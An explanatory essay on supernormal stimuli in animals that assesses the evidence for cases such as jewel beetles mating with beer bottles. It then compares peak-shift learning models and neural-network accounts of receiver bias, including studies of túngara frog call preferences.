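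Gwynne and Rentz suggested two cues. The glass was a shiny brown like the female's wing covers, and the bumps reflected light much as the small pits on her back do. They did not test the cues separately. The wine bottle differed from the stubbies in shade, and wine bottles generally differ in size and shape too, so its failure can't show which difference mattered. Gwynne said in Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles* (2011) that they had "surmised" the explanation. Separating the cues would require a smooth brown bottle and a bumpy one of another colour.

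An anecdote suggests that males may be attracted to objects without brown glass or bumps. In *the males didn't seem to care…*, Hanlon describes photographing *Julodimorpha* beetles at Kalbarri, also in Western Australia, and seeing a male land on the red brake light of his car. He thought the beetle had mistaken the light for a female, though a single landing could have had other causes.

It is also unproven that the bottle is supernormal, because nobody tested whether males would choose it over a female. Their refusal to leave the bottle suggests strong attraction, but they might persist even if it were no more attractive than a female, because they can never finish mating with it. In the Live Science interview, Gwynne said that males had evolved to prefer the largest brown females because larger females carry more eggs. Such a preference would make an enormous brown object especially attractive,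 but the observations at Dongara did not test for it.

Popular accounts make the strongest claims about harm. *The Giant Jewel Beetle That Mates With Beer Bottles* states that the behaviour seriously threatens the survival of the species, while the original note says only that discarded bottles "potentially could cause great interference" with mating. Ants can kill a male on a bottle, and Rentz recalled in 2011 that the more attractive bottles had the remains of many beetles around them. But showing harm to the population would require evidence that females went unmated or that beetles declined where bottles were common, and Scientific American reported that nobody had studied this. Hanlon found the beetles flying commonly over the heath at Kalbarri, which gives no sign of a collapse but is little evidence about other places.

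Gwynne wrote to the brewery and received no reply. Rentz noticed that later bottles had no bumps. One story says the brewery made the change to save the beetles, but the two men could not confirm that their work was the reason.

### How strong each case is

The evidence for these cases varies in strength, although textbooks often present them together as if it did not. Researchers varied the features separately in only some cases, and the exaggerated object did not always have to compete with the natural one.

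| Case | Separate features tested | Compared with the natural object | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herring gull eggs | Size, shape, colour and speckling | Yes, with real eggs | Controlled and quantitative |
| Fritillary wingbeats | Speed, size, colour, pattern and path | No, only with other models | Controlled and quantitative, but not shown to be supernormal |
| Plovers' white egg | Not fully | Yes, with real eggs | Demonstrated once |
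| Oystercatchers' giant egg | Mainly size | Yes, with real eggs | Demonstrated once |
| Jewel beetles | None | No | Observed only |

The herring gull eggs are the best evidence of the five, even though other researchers would struggle to repeat the procedure exactly. Comparable counts support the gull chicks' striped rod, but researchers still disagree about its natural counterpart. Magnus's experiments show that males approach faster models more often, over a wide range of speeds, but not that a male would leave a real female for one.

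The beetles' grade reflects the lack of an experiment, and more sightings won't change it. Van Den Berg notes that other people have since posted the behaviour on social media, and a photograph from Shark Bay shows four males on one bottle, so it clearly happens. A short experiment with a few smooth bottles and a tethered female would reveal much more about why the males do it.

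## First explanation: peak shift from discrimination learning

Nobody knows exactly what a wild gull has learned about eggs before it meets a large green one. In a laboratory, the experimenter decides which stimuli an animal learns to respond to and which it learns to ignore, and this training often shifts the animal's preference past the rewarded stimulus (S+). If experience in the wild has the same effect, supernormal preferences could arise from ordinary learning, whether or not they ever benefited the animal.

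### Hanson's pigeons

In 1956 Guttman and Kalish rewarded pigeons for pecking at a small disc lit with greenish light of 550 nanometres (nm). They then showed the birds 11 wavelengths from 490 to 610 nm in random order and counted the pecks. The birds pecked most at 550 nm, and pecking declined on both sides in a bell-shaped curve.

Hanson used the same procedure in 1959 but added a second colour for four of his five groups of birds. All five groups earned food for pecking at 550 nm, the S+. Pecking at the second colour, the S−, earned nothing. The S− was 555, 560, 570 or 590 nm, depending on the group. The fifth group, the control, never saw an S−. According to *A step to the left and a jump to the right*, the control birds pecked most at 550 nm, while the others pecked most at a shorter wavelength, on the side away from S−. The closer S− was to S+, the further the peak moved.

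The shift was limited. Livesey and McLaren (2009), in *Discrimination and Generalization Along a Simple Dimension*, point out that birds trained with an S− of 560 nm strongly preferred 540 nm to the 550 nm that had earned them food, but pecked far less at 530 nm and below. If they had learned to peck at whichever light had the shorter wavelength, they should have kept pecking at 530 nm. The discrimination groups also pecked more at their new peaks than the control birds did at 550 nm, which proved harder to explain than the shift.

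Researchers have since found peak shift in chickens, goldfish, rats, guinea pigs, horses, monkeys and humans, and with faces, tilted lines and locations as well as colours. Pigeons tested only with colours around S− show the mirror image, pecking least at a colour just beyond S−, on the side away from S+. But researchers can only find a shift if they know how to order the stimuli. Caldicott, Pike and colleagues (2024), in *Odour generalisation and detection dog training*, note that no agreed scale exists for how similar two smells are to a dog. A dog trained to find one explosive and ignore another substance may well have a shifted peak, but nobody can say which smell would draw its strongest response.

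### Subtracting one curve from another

Kenneth Spence proposed the best-known explanation in 1937, before Hanson's experiment. In his account, reward builds up a tendency to respond, called excitation, which is strongest at S+ and spreads to similar stimuli. Lack of reward builds up an opposing tendency, called inhibition, around S−. The strength of the response to any stimulus is its excitation minus its inhibition.

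Suppose that both curves are Gaussian, the standard bell shape, with a standard deviation of 15 nm. Excitation has a height of 1 and centres on 550 nm, and inhibition has a height of 0.6 and centres on 560 nm. The response *R* to a wavelength *x* is then:

*R*(*x*) = exp[−(*x* − 550)² / 450] − 0.6 exp[−(*x* − 560)² / 450]

At S+, excitation is 1 and inhibition is 0.48, which leaves a response of 0.52. At 544 nm, excitation falls slightly to 0.92, but inhibition falls to 0.34, so the response rises to its peak of 0.58. The peak lies beyond S+ because the excitation curve is almost flat near its top, while the inhibition curve is steep there, so a small step away from S− reduces inhibition more than excitation. Farther from S−, the response declines, reaching 0.33 at 530 nm, and Hanson's pigeons showed the same decline.

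If S− moves to 590 nm, hardly any inhibition reaches S+, and the peak shifts by only 0.6 nm. Spence's model therefore predicts the correct direction and explains why a distant S− has little effect. With the heights fixed, however, the shift does not keep growing as S− moves closer to S+. An S− at 555 nm moves the peak 5.1 nm, less than the 5.9 nm for an S− at 560 nm, because the two curves nearly coincide and the subtraction mostly lowers the whole curve. Matching Hanson's pattern requires stronger inhibition for the closer S−, which is a reasonable assumption because a pigeon needs more inhibition to stop pecking at a colour so similar to the rewarded one. Raising the inhibition to 0.9 moves the peak about 10 nm.

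Independent evidence supports Spence's assumption about how inhibition spreads. Collins's *Generalization and Decision Theory* describes a 1963 experiment by Honig and colleagues in which a plain white disc was S+ and a white disc with a black line was S−. Pigeons pecked more when the line was tilted away from its trained angle, so inhibition was strongest at that angle and weakened on either side. Hearst later measured excitation and inhibition curves separately and found that subtracting one from the other gave roughly the right result. However, responding sometimes fell most at S+ instead of at S−.

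Spence's model gets the height of the peak wrong. Subtraction can only lower a response, so every group trained with an S− should have a lower peak than the control group. In the worked example, the peak is 0.58 instead of 1. Hanson found that the groups trained with an S− had higher peaks than the control group.

### Why the new peak is higher

Animals often respond faster to a rewarded stimulus once another stimulus is no longer rewarded, an effect called behavioural contrast. If contrast multiplied all response rates by the same factor, Spence's curve could reach any height without changing shape. But nothing in his model produces the extra responding, so the height remains unexplained.

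Collins examined the extra pecks by measuring the intervals between them. When his pigeons showed peak shift, they spent more of the time pecking at colours beyond S+, but kept to the rhythm they had learned for S+ rather than pecking faster. He thought contrast might work the same way, though his evidence was equivocal. He favoured a decision-theory account in which the bird treats a test colour sometimes as S+ and sometimes as S−.

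Another solution assumes a different learning process. In Donald Blough's 1975 model, and in later ones by McLaren and Mackintosh, each colour activates many small units, called elements, and similar colours share most of them. The response is the sum of the active elements' strengths. After each trial, those strengths change in proportion to the error, the difference between the reward the animal received and the reward it expected.

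The elements that S+ and S− share lose strength whenever S− appears without food. The response to S+ then falls too low, so the next rewarded trial strengthens all the elements S+ activates, including those S− does not share. After many rounds, the elements on the side of S+ away from S− have become very strong. A colour slightly beyond S+ in that direction activates more of these strong elements and fewer of the weakened ones.

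In a simplified version of this process, the 15 nm bell curve used earlier represents how much two colours overlap, and training continues until the response is exactly 1 at S+ and 0 at S−. With S− at 560 nm, excitation must reach 2.79 and inhibition 2.23, and the peak rises above the control value.

| S− (nm) | Spence, fixed strengths: peak (nm) | Height | Error correction: peak (nm) | Height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
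| None | 550.0 | 1.00 | 550.0 | 1.00 |
| 590 | 549.4 | 0.98 | 550.0 | 1.00 |
| 570 | 545.9 | 0.80 | 547.0 | 1.03 |
| 560 | 544.1 | 0.58 | 541.9 | 1.33 |
| 555 | 544.9 | 0.47 | 538.6 | 2.18 |

Error correction produces the higher peak and makes the shift grow steadily as S− approaches S+. The exact figures assume perfect training, which real pigeons seldom reach. The response to S+ ends at 1 with or without an S−, so behavioural contrast at S+ still needs a separate explanation.

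A second test separates the two models. Hinson and Higa (1989), in *Stimulus variation and dimensional contrast*, rewarded four pigeons for pecking at any of 12 colours from 596 to 618 nm, but not at four shorter wavelengths (S−). The birds pecked most at about 608 nm. At 618 nm, the rewarded colour furthest from S−, they pecked less, by 10 to 25% of the maximum rate. According to Hinson and Higa, only Blough's model predicts this hump. But Blough's model also implies that the hump should shrink when the S− colours are moved away from the rewarded ones, and the hump barely changed when this was done.

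The range of rewarded colours did move the peak. In a second experiment, with three other birds, the peak was at 608 nm when the rewarded colours extended to 616 nm, and at 600 nm when they stopped at 608 nm. This is possibly because a colour in the middle of the range has rewarded neighbours on both sides, while a colour at the end has them on only one.

This matters for supernormal stimuli because an animal in the wild rarely has a single S+. A gull, for example, sits on eggs of somewhat different sizes and colours. Hinson and Higa's pigeons also had a range of rewarded stimuli, and they preferred one inside it. The experiment didn't test colours beyond 618 nm, but the pigeons' pecking was already declining before that point. Peak shift would produce a supernormal preference only if it moved the peak beyond all the natural variation the animal has met.

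### Training without mistakes

In 1964 Herbert Terrace reported that peak shift depends on how the animal learns to ignore S−. Usually a pigeon first pecks at S− many times without reward. Terrace avoided this by introducing S− early in training, at first so briefly and dimly that the birds hardly ever pecked at it. He then gradually made it brighter and longer. Birds trained this way discriminated well but showed neither peak shift nor behavioural contrast.

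One interpretation is that unrewarded pecks make S− unpleasant, and the bird's preference shifts because it is avoiding S−. An animal that never made a mistake would then have nothing to avoid. The result is awkward for Spence's account, which needs a source of inhibition, but it does not prove that errorless training leaves no inhibition. A bird that hardly pecks at S− or similar stimuli will produce a flat, low curve around S− whether or not it is inhibited.

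Peak shift can also disappear with further training, even in animals that made mistakes while learning. In another of Terrace's experiments, pigeons showed peak shift after 15 sessions of discrimination training but not after 60, although their curves remained lopsided. Either the effect of the mistakes had worn off or further training had changed what the birds knew about S+. Most wild adults have had far more than 60 encounters with the objects they need to recognise. If peak shift fades with practice in nature too, it should be strongest in young or inexperienced animals.

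### Averages and rules

Adaptation level theory explains peak shift without excitation or inhibition curves. In this theory, an animal learns how far S+ lies from the average of all the stimuli it has experienced on the same scale. Testing with new stimuli changes that average, and the preferred stimulus moves with it.

*A step to the left and a jump to the right* tested this with 24 students and a blue square shown for one of 11 durations, numbered from shortest to longest. In one condition, S+ was number 8 and S− was number 10, so the average was 9 and students had to respond to the square one step below it. The test used all 11 durations, which lowered the average to 6.98 and the predicted peak to 5.98. In the reverse condition, with S+ at 10 and S− at 8, the same reasoning predicts a peak at 7.98, close to S−, whereas Spence's model predicts one above 10.

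The students' responses averaged position 6.75 in the first condition and 9.09 in the second. The paper presents both results as support for adaptation level, though the shifts were much smaller than predicted. The 9.09 is weaker evidence than it looks because the series ended at 11. Even a curve that peaked exactly at 10 would have averaged less than 10, since it had more room below the peak than above it.

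Two earlier experiments are more convincing. Thomas and colleagues reported in 1991 that people trained on the dim end of a series of lights, with a brighter S−, shifted their responses towards S− when most of the test lights were brighter still. Bizo and McMahon found a similar result with durations in 2007. The peak fell between S+ and S−, where Spence's model cannot produce one. The range of test stimuli therefore affects responses in its own right, at least in people.

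But adaptation-level theory predicts the opposite of Hanson's main result. When the test colours centre on S+, the average moves from halfway between S+ and S− to S+ itself, so the peak should shift by about half the distance between them. An S− at 560 nm should shift it by 5 nm and an S− at 590 nm by 20 nm. In Hanson's pigeons, the peak shifted less when S− was further away. The theory would also have trouble explaining how a plover that has sat on brown eggs for weeks responds to its first white one, because a single egg can hardly change the bird's average.

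People can also work out a rule, such as "the darker one goes on the left". A person following a rule should do best at the extremes of the scale, where it is easiest to apply. Livesey and McLaren found that most human experiments with simple stimuli gave this result, whereas animals' responses usually declined at the extremes. They therefore tried to make a rule hard to find. They trained 32 people to sort two almost identical greens, mixing in unrelated patterns to make the greens hard to compare.

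At first these people were most accurate with hues a few steps beyond the trained ones, as in peak shift. As the test went on and they saw a wider range of colours, they became most accurate at the extremes. In a second experiment, this change appeared in people who hadn't been able to say how the two greens differed. Those who had noticed the difference during training did best at the extremes from the start.

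Lee and Livesey (2018), in *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules*, let people find a rule and then made it unreliable for some of them. One category of pictures had larger, bluer circles and the other had smaller, greener ones, and each person had to attend to either size or colour. People whose rule worked throughout the test did best at the extremes. Those whose rule worked on only half the trials showed peak shift, and their behaviour depended on whether the rule had applied on the previous trial. People seem to learn both the rule and the appearance of the stimuli, and to fall back on appearance when the rule fails.

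Testing the extremes of the scale therefore helps to distinguish rule-following from peak shift. Magnus's fritillaries, which preferred the fastest flutter his first machine could produce, seem to have responded more like people following a rule than like Hanson's pigeons. But a butterfly is unlikely to have worked out a rule about wingbeats, so a response curve that keeps rising must sometimes have another cause.

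### Moving the S−

Three recent sets of experiments are relevant to the prediction that moving S− should move the preference, though none was mainly intended to test it.

Strang and Muth (2023), in *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, trained bumblebees to tell apart two of six artificial flower colours, labelled A to F from green to blue. C flowers held sugar water and F flowers held plain water. In an unrewarded test with all six colours, the bees visited B, which is on the far side of C from F, about as often as C. Strang and Muth call this a weak peak shift, although visits did not peak beyond C, the S+. Bees trained with C alone showed no shift, as Spence would predict, but they had also learned less well.

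In the third experiment, D was the S+ and F remained the S−, so the two were closer together. The bees clearly preferred D to everything else, so the shift disappeared, whereas Hanson's results suggest it should have grown. Strang and Muth suggest that the harder task narrowed the excitation and inhibition curves until they no longer overlapped. This could be right, but it weakens the theory's predictions, because a closer S− increases the shift if the curves keep their width and can abolish it if they narrow. The theory can predict which will happen only if somebody measures the widths before the test.

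The second study, *Role of Cue Training, Context, and Stimulus Intensity on Fear Generalization* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), used fear conditioning. People saw circles of different sizes and got an electric shock after most appearances of a medium-sized one, number 6 in a series of 11. The safe S− was the smallest circle for one group and the largest for another, while a third group had no safe circle. Everyone then rated how likely a shock was after each size.

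When the smallest circle was safe, people expected a shock most after the largest, five steps beyond S+, but when the largest was safe, expectation peaked at the medium circle and did not shift towards the small ones. Spence's model predicts the same amount of shift in both directions, and little of it when S− is so far from S+. Among people who had no safe circle, expectation still peaked at number 9 for those who reported using a linear rule, such as "the bigger the circle, the greater the danger". Larger size seems to have raised expectation by itself, which added to the effect of a small S− and opposed the effect of a large one.

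The groups were small, with fewer than 30 people in each of the two safe-circle comparisons, and people described their rules only after the test. Those who said they had judged by similarity showed no shift. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about using peak shift to explain the preference for oversized eggs. If a gull has a similar bias towards large objects, it could prefer a giant egg without having learned to reject a small one.

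The third study, *When time matters* (Alcalá, Lee and Urcelay, 2026), put an S− on each side of S+. In two online experiments with about 250 people each, an aqua rectangle signalled that lightning was likely, while a slightly greener one and a slightly bluer one were never followed by lightning. In both experiments, people's expectation of lightning peaked at the aqua rectangle and fell on either side. Subtraction predicts this, because the two S− push the peak in opposite directions. A simple rule would not have helped, because one S− was greener than S+ and the other was bluer.

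The experiments were about the delay between a signal and its outcome, so they had no comparison group with only one S−. Alcalá and colleagues also fixed the peak at S+ when they fitted curves to the data, although the unfitted averages peaked there too. According to Caldicott and colleagues, experiments on animals similarly show that an S− on each side of S+ controls where the peak falls, and that moving both closer to S+ narrows the curve.

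### From the laboratory to the nest

Peak shift may explain supernormal stimuli because recognising one thing means rejecting others. A gull that rolls eggs back into its nest has to leave pebbles where they are. A male butterfly that chases everything orange wastes time on dead leaves and other species. The pebbles, leaves and other species are each a natural S−. If most of these are smaller, duller or slower than the real object, the animal's preference should shift towards larger, brighter or faster versions of that object.

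This explanation requires no new mechanism, since peak shift occurs in birds, fish, mammals and probably insects, many of them close relatives of animals with supernormal preferences. The preference for exaggeration need not have been useful, as long as rejecting the wrong objects was. Peak shift could also operate on several features at once. If their effects add up, as they seemed to for the Groningen gulls, a modest shift in each might make a dummy far more attractive than any real egg.

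Peak shift also predicts what an animal should prefer when researchers know what it has to reject. If the faster flashes of rivals and old females act as S− for male green bottle flies, the males should prefer a rate slightly below a young female's, in a range that Eichorn and colleagues did not test. A bird that has to reject both pebbles and the oversized eggs of a parasite has an S− on each side of the normal egg size, so it should prefer eggs of about that size.

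For the classic cases, though, this explanation is mostly guesswork. Gulls might prefer green eggs because they have learned to ignore the brown ground around the nest, but nobody has shown that the ground plays this role. The nearest thing to a test comes from birds that learn what a mate should look like from their parents, because the mother and father can serve as S+ and S−.

Another difficulty is how far some preferences extend. Hanson's pigeons preferred a colour about 10 nm from S+, and their responses soon fell off beyond it, whereas the oystercatchers' giant egg and the fritillaries' preferred wingbeat lay far outside the natural range. Peak shift can explain why a preference moves away from the natural object in a particular direction, but in Spence's model the response falls again not far beyond that object. Explaining preferences that extend so far requires another factor, such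 as the effect of size in the fear experiment.

The gull chicks are a different case, because Ross-Smith's incubator-hatched birds preferred the striped rod without any training. If peak shift explains their preference, natural selection must have acted against responses to the wrong stimuli in earlier generations.

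## Second explanation: untested preferences in any recognition system

Peak shift requires a wrong object that the animal, or its ancestors, had to reject. In *Selection of exaggerated male traits by female aesthetic senses* (1993), Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak offered an explanation without this requirement, in which receiver biases are a by-product of recognition itself. They called such biases "inevitable" and suggested that these biases may be enough to explain why males of many species have elaborate ornaments.

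### What selection leaves open

Suppose the females of some bird species recognise males by their long tails. One female might be strongly attracted to a tail twice as long as any male's, while another might ignore it. This difference would not affect how many chicks they have, because neither ever sees such a tail. Arak and Enquist called this kind of attraction a hidden preference.

So far, the argument shows only that responses outside the training range are free to vary. They could all be weaker than the response to a real male. We can expect some to be stronger because the female perceives many features, such as tail length, colour and the pitch of a song. The real male draws the strongest response only if no change in these features, alone or together, would strengthen it. If her response is still rising with tail length at the real male's length, for example, a slightly longer tail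 will draw a slightly stronger response.

Selection for recognition only requires females to respond strongly enough to males, so the typical male need not produce the strongest possible response. If recognition depended on one feature, he might by luck have the version that females respond to most. With dozens of features, it would be a remarkable coincidence if no change to them strengthened the response, unless selection specifically favoured females who preferred the typical male to every variation on him.

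If the slope in this picture were even, about half of all small random changes to a natural object would strengthen the animal's response, but most of the alterations that experimenters make weaken it. Either real animals' responses peak closer to the natural object than the argument suggests, or they soon weaken in most directions of change. How far a response keeps rising depends on the form of the rule the animal uses.

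### One egg and two rules

Take a bird that has to accept eggs 6 cm long and reject pebbles 2 cm long, and that judges them only by their length in centimetres, *L*. One rule that would work is a logistic unit, a standard component of neural networks that converts its input into a number between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. With an input of 2(*L* − 4), the response is:

*R*(*L*) = 1 / (1 + exp[−2(*L* − 4)])

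Another is a unit tuned to 6 cm, with a Gaussian curve that has a standard deviation of 2 cm:

*R*(*L*) = exp[−(*L* − 6)² / 8]

| Length (cm) | Logistic unit | Gaussian unit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (pebble) | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 6 (egg) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

If the bird accepts anything that scores above 0.5, both rules sort eggs from pebbles correctly. But the logistic unit gives a 12 cm egg a response of almost exactly 1, while the Gaussian unit gives it 0.01. No amount of practice with normal eggs and pebbles would reveal which rule the bird was using. Whether the bird responds supernormally depends on the form of its rule as well as the task that shaped it.

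The pebbles still matter, because they determine which way the logistic curve rises. If the bird had to reject objects longer than its eggs, a logistic unit would have to respond more to shorter ones. Peak shift depends on S− in the same way. But in Spence's model, which subtracts one gradient from another, the response soon falls again as the stimulus becomes more extreme, whereas the logistic unit's response never falls. A logistic rule could therefore explain preferences that extend far beyond the natural range, such as the oystercatchers' preference for a giant egg.

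A response that never falls can still produce a preference too weak to notice. The logistic unit's response rises by only 0.018 between the normal egg and the giant one. If random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 affected each response and the bird took the egg with the higher score, it would choose the giant egg about 74% of the time. With noise of 0.1, the figure would drop to 55%, and an experimenter would need hundreds of trials to detect the preference. If the bird instead compared the unit's inputs, 4 for the normal egg and 16 for the giant one, it would choose the giant egg almost every time.

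Ghirlanda and Enquist's geometric model suggests why a nervous system might use one form or the other. They describe a stimulus by the activity it causes in each of the animal's receptors. To measure the overlap between two stimuli, they multiply the two activities in each receptor and add up the products. Suppose a familiar light excites two receptors to 0.4 each. Its overlap with itself is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.32. A brighter light that excites both to 0.6 has an overlap of 0.48 with the familiar one, and a dimmer light that excites both to 0.2 has an overlap of 0.16. The bright and dim lights are equally far from the familiar one, so a rule based on distance would produce the same response to both, weaker than the response to the familiar light. A rule based on overlap produces a stronger response to the brighter light than to the familiar one.

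An artificial neuron computes overlap by multiplying each input by a number called a weight and adding up the results. There is some evidence that animals do something similar. Ghirlanda (2002), in *Intensity generalisation*, reviewed experiments on stimulus intensity and found them hard to reconcile with models based on distance. Several simple models could reproduce the results, provided they described the sense organs realistically.

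But an overlap rule doesn't make every response keep rising. Along a rearrangement dimension such as wavelength, the response falls because the overlap with the familiar stimulus shrinks. The response to egg length is harder to predict. Seen from the same distance, a longer egg excites the receptors that a normal egg excites and some others as well. If eggs have never excited those other receptors, selection for egg recognition has not set their weights, so they could strengthen or weaken the response.

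### Networks and signals that evolve together

Enquist and Arak tested their idea with artificial neural networks, which are computer models made of linked, simulated neurons. According to Down To Earth's *Turning on the sexually fastidious female*, the input in their 1993 study represented a male bird with a certain tail length, and the strength of the output represented the female's response. They trained the network with a procedure that imitated natural selection. In early studies of this kind, networks that only had to recognise simple patterns developed a bias towards larger ones.

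Their 1994 model dealt with symmetry. Two computer scientists, Bullock and Cliff (1996), rebuilt it and described it in detail in *Modelling Biases and Biasing Models*. The model had an artificial retina of seven by seven cells, each with a red, a green and a blue receptor. All 147 receptors fed into each of 15 neurons, and these fed into a single decision neuron, with about 2,200 weights in total. The signal was a pattern of five by five coloured squares. The network had to respond to it and not to three distractors, which in the rebuilt version were a white pattern, a black one and a random one. Each pattern appeared in nine positions on the retina and four orientations, making 36 views.

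Bullock and Cliff's version of the procedure ran as follows:

1. Start with random weights and a random signal.
2. Score the pair by taking the average response to the signal over all 36 views and subtracting the average response to the distractors.
3. Copy the network, giving each weight a 1% chance of a small random change. Keep the copy if it scores better than the original. Repeat this many times.
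4. Leave the network alone and change the signal in the same way, with a 5% chance of a change in each colour value. Keep the changes that raise the score.
5. Go back to step 3.

Enquist and Arak made 100 copies at each stage and ran 500 rounds. By the end, the networks discriminated almost perfectly, and the signals had developed bright, pure colours and marked symmetry. Enquist and Arak had not rewarded symmetry itself, and they concluded that it might be a by-product of having to recognise an object in any position or orientation. A pattern that looks the same after every quarter turn has nine different views instead of 36, so it is easier for the network to recognise.

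This result challenged a popular explanation of why animals prefer symmetrical mates. Most animals have small random differences between their left and right sides, which biologists call fluctuating asymmetry. Some biologists think a symmetrical body is a sign that an animal developed well under stress, so a female who prefers symmetry gets a healthier mate. If the preference comes from recognition alone, it could exist even where symmetry is unrelated to health.

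Rufus Johnstone reached a similar conclusion in the same issue of *Nature*, arguing, also from a network model, that females might prefer symmetrical males as a by-product of selection for recognising mates. For example, suppose a female has met only two kinds of male, one with the left tail feather 1 cm longer and the other with the right feather 1 cm longer. Each kind produces a Gaussian gradient with a height of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5 cm, and the two gradients add up. Her response to either familiar male is then 1.41, but her response to a symmetrical male, which she has never seen, is 1.60. The advantage would disappear if the gradients were much narrower, because neither would reach the symmetrical male.

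A preference for the symmetrical male differs from a preference for giant eggs because the symmetrical male falls between the males that shaped the response, while a giant egg is larger than any egg that did. Evidence that receivers prefer an unfamiliar average is therefore weak support for the claim that they prefer unfamiliar extremes.

### Objections to the network models

Bullock and Cliff ran the rebuilt model 20 times and confirmed its basic result, that the signals became brighter and more symmetrical than random patterns. They then questioned the model's use of four orientations. Quarter turns suit a square pattern on a square retina, but an animal sees objects tilted at any angle. When they used 16 orientations, 22.5 degrees apart, the signals lost their structure and became close to a single bold colour.

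Uniform patterns are symmetrical too, but Enquist and Arak set out to explain natural ornaments, which are both symmetrical and complex. Bullock and Cliff also started 20 runs with perfectly symmetrical patterns, and these too became nearly uniform in colour. The bias could not preserve even a complex symmetrical pattern that already existed. Bullock and Cliff concluded that the original signals had exploited the limited set of views rather than a general property of visual systems.

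The number of views explains much of this. With quarter turns, a complex pattern with the right symmetry is as easy to recognise as a plain one, since each has nine distinct views. With 16 orientations, the same complex pattern has 36 distinct views, while a plain one, apart from its edges, still has nine. Concentric rings would also look the same at every angle, and Bullock and Cliff had expected them to evolve. Perhaps rings didn't evolve because a five-by-five grid is too coarse to draw them. If so, the plain colours could be partly an artefact of the grid.

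In their simulation, Enquist and Arak assumed some random noise in the decision neuron but scored each network by its average performance over endless trials, so even a tiny improvement raised its score. When Bullock and Cliff drew a new random value for each presentation, small improvements often went unrewarded, and the signals became only slightly more symmetrical than random patterns.

The bright colours are also doubtful evidence. Whenever a random change took a colour value past the end of its scale, the program reset it to the end, which made extreme colours more likely whatever the network preferred. Bullock and Cliff add that simple networks tend to favour extreme inputs, which is a receiver bias. The colours may therefore be due partly to the kind of bias Enquist and Arak's theory describes and partly to the way their program handled colour values.

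One of Bullock and Cliff's findings supports the idea of hidden preferences better than the symmetry did. They started some runs with a signal of a single bold colour, and it sometimes evolved into another, for example from solid green to solid blue. They attribute the change to biases in the network's initial random weights. Networks with the same task can thus favour different colours for no useful reason, as the hidden-preference account predicts.

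Even here, the distractors partly shaped the networks' preference. They included white and black, so the networks lost points for responding to either, which left six other colours at the extremes of the scale. The networks' preference for a bold colour other than white or black resembles a response shaped by S−, and only the choice among the six was arbitrary.

Marian Stamp Dawkins and Tim Guilford objected more broadly in 1995 that such networks are too simple to tell us much about real nervous systems. Their simplicity could exaggerate the problem, because the networks had only one kind of object to recognise, whereas a gull uses the same eyes and brain to recognise eggs, chicks, mates, food and predators. Each additional task tests more of the brain's responses. But a larger brain also has more connections than its tasks can determine. Modern image classifiers are vastly larger than Enquist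 and Arak's networks, and people can still construct inputs that they misclassify with confidence, so size alone evidently doesn't prevent untested responses. It is more useful to check whether a simple network can predict what a real animal will do.

### Predicting the responses of túngara frogs

Female túngara frogs, a small tropical species, find mates by following the males' calls. Researchers can test calls that no frog has ever made by playing them through a loudspeaker and seeing whether a female approaches. This makes the species a good test for the networks.

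In *Neural networks predict response biases of female túngara frogs* (1998), Phelps and Ryan evolved simple networks to recognise the frog's call. The networks accurately predicted how real females responded to many new calls, and the predictions remained stable across several network designs. Phelps and Ryan suggest that how strongly a female responds to a call may often be a by-product of selection for recognising her own species.

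The stability across designs partly answers Dawkins and Guilford, because it means the predictions did not depend on one convenient arrangement of neurons. It is less clear that the networks predicted any supernormal preferences. Phelps and Ryan compared how well the networks and the frogs generalized to new calls, and a network could score well by correctly predicting that females respond less to calls unlike the real one. To support the stronger claim, a network would have to predict which unfamiliar calls females prefer to the natural call.

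In *History influences signal recognition*, Phelps and Ryan (2000) then asked whether a network's past affects its responses. All the networks ultimately had to recognise the túngara frog's call, but their histories differed. Some had first evolved to recognise a sequence of calls that approximated those of the frog's supposed ancestors, while others had less realistic histories. All of them became equally good at recognising the final call, yet they responded differently to new calls. The closer a network's history was to the frog's supposed history, the better its responses predicted those of real females.

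This is the best evidence in this line of work for Enquist and Arak's central claim. The networks responded indistinguishably to the call they had all evolved to recognise but differently to other calls, so evolving to recognise that call had not determined how they responded to the rest.

A preference that seems untested may have been under selection in the past. Phelps, Ryan and Rand (2001), in *Vestigial preference functions in neural networks and túngara frogs*, found that networks with a realistic history had a bias towards calls like those of the ancestors. If frogs have the same bias, a call that no living male makes could attract females because their ancestors once had to recognise something like it. The preference would be left over from an earlier training range and have no function now.

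An experimenter who studied only living frogs could easily mistake a preference left over from their ancestors for an accidental one. To tell them apart, researchers need to reconstruct the ancestors' calls, and any error in the reconstruction also affects the training history. The networks' good predictions give some support to the assumed history, but a false history could also produce good predictions if it happened to push the networks in the right direction. The comparison with less realistic histories makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

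### Whether selection would remove a costly bias

A hidden preference does the receiver no harm unless a signal exploits it. A female could then waste time on an unsuitable male, or a bird could raise another species' chick. If the preference varies in strength among receivers and offspring inherit that variation, selection can weaken the harmful preference.

Endler and Basolo (1998), in *Sensory ecology, receiver biases and sexual selection*, argue that sensory biases can change, although some biologists have treated them as fixed. They point out that populations vary in their sensory properties and that nervous systems continually evolve as environments change. So a bias may explain how an exaggerated signal first gained an advantage, but the signal's persistence needs a separate explanation.

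Enquist and Arak's 1994 model can't properly test what happens to a bias when the signal's interests differ from the receiver's, because the network and the signal shared the same score. Any change that made the signal easier to recognise benefited both, so no bias ever harmed the network. The signal was more like a flower that helps a bee find nectar than a cheat that gains at the bee's expense.

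The egg example illustrates what a correction might involve. Suppose a parasite begins to lay 12 cm eggs in the bird's nest. Adjusting a single logistic unit cannot make the bird reject these eggs, because any version that accepts a 6 cm egg and rejects a 2 cm pebble will also accept a 12 cm egg. The bird needs a second unit that responds to very long eggs and subtracts from the first. If the second unit has an input of 2(*L* − 9), the response to a 12 cm egg falls from almost 1 to 0.002, while the response to a normal egg stays at 0.98.

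After the correction, the combined response peaks at 6.5 cm, where it is 0.987, so the bird still very slightly prefers eggs longer than its own. The correction also doesn't protect it from eggs with the wrong colour or speckles. Selection corrects the errors that receivers actually make, and a signaller may then find a different error to exploit.

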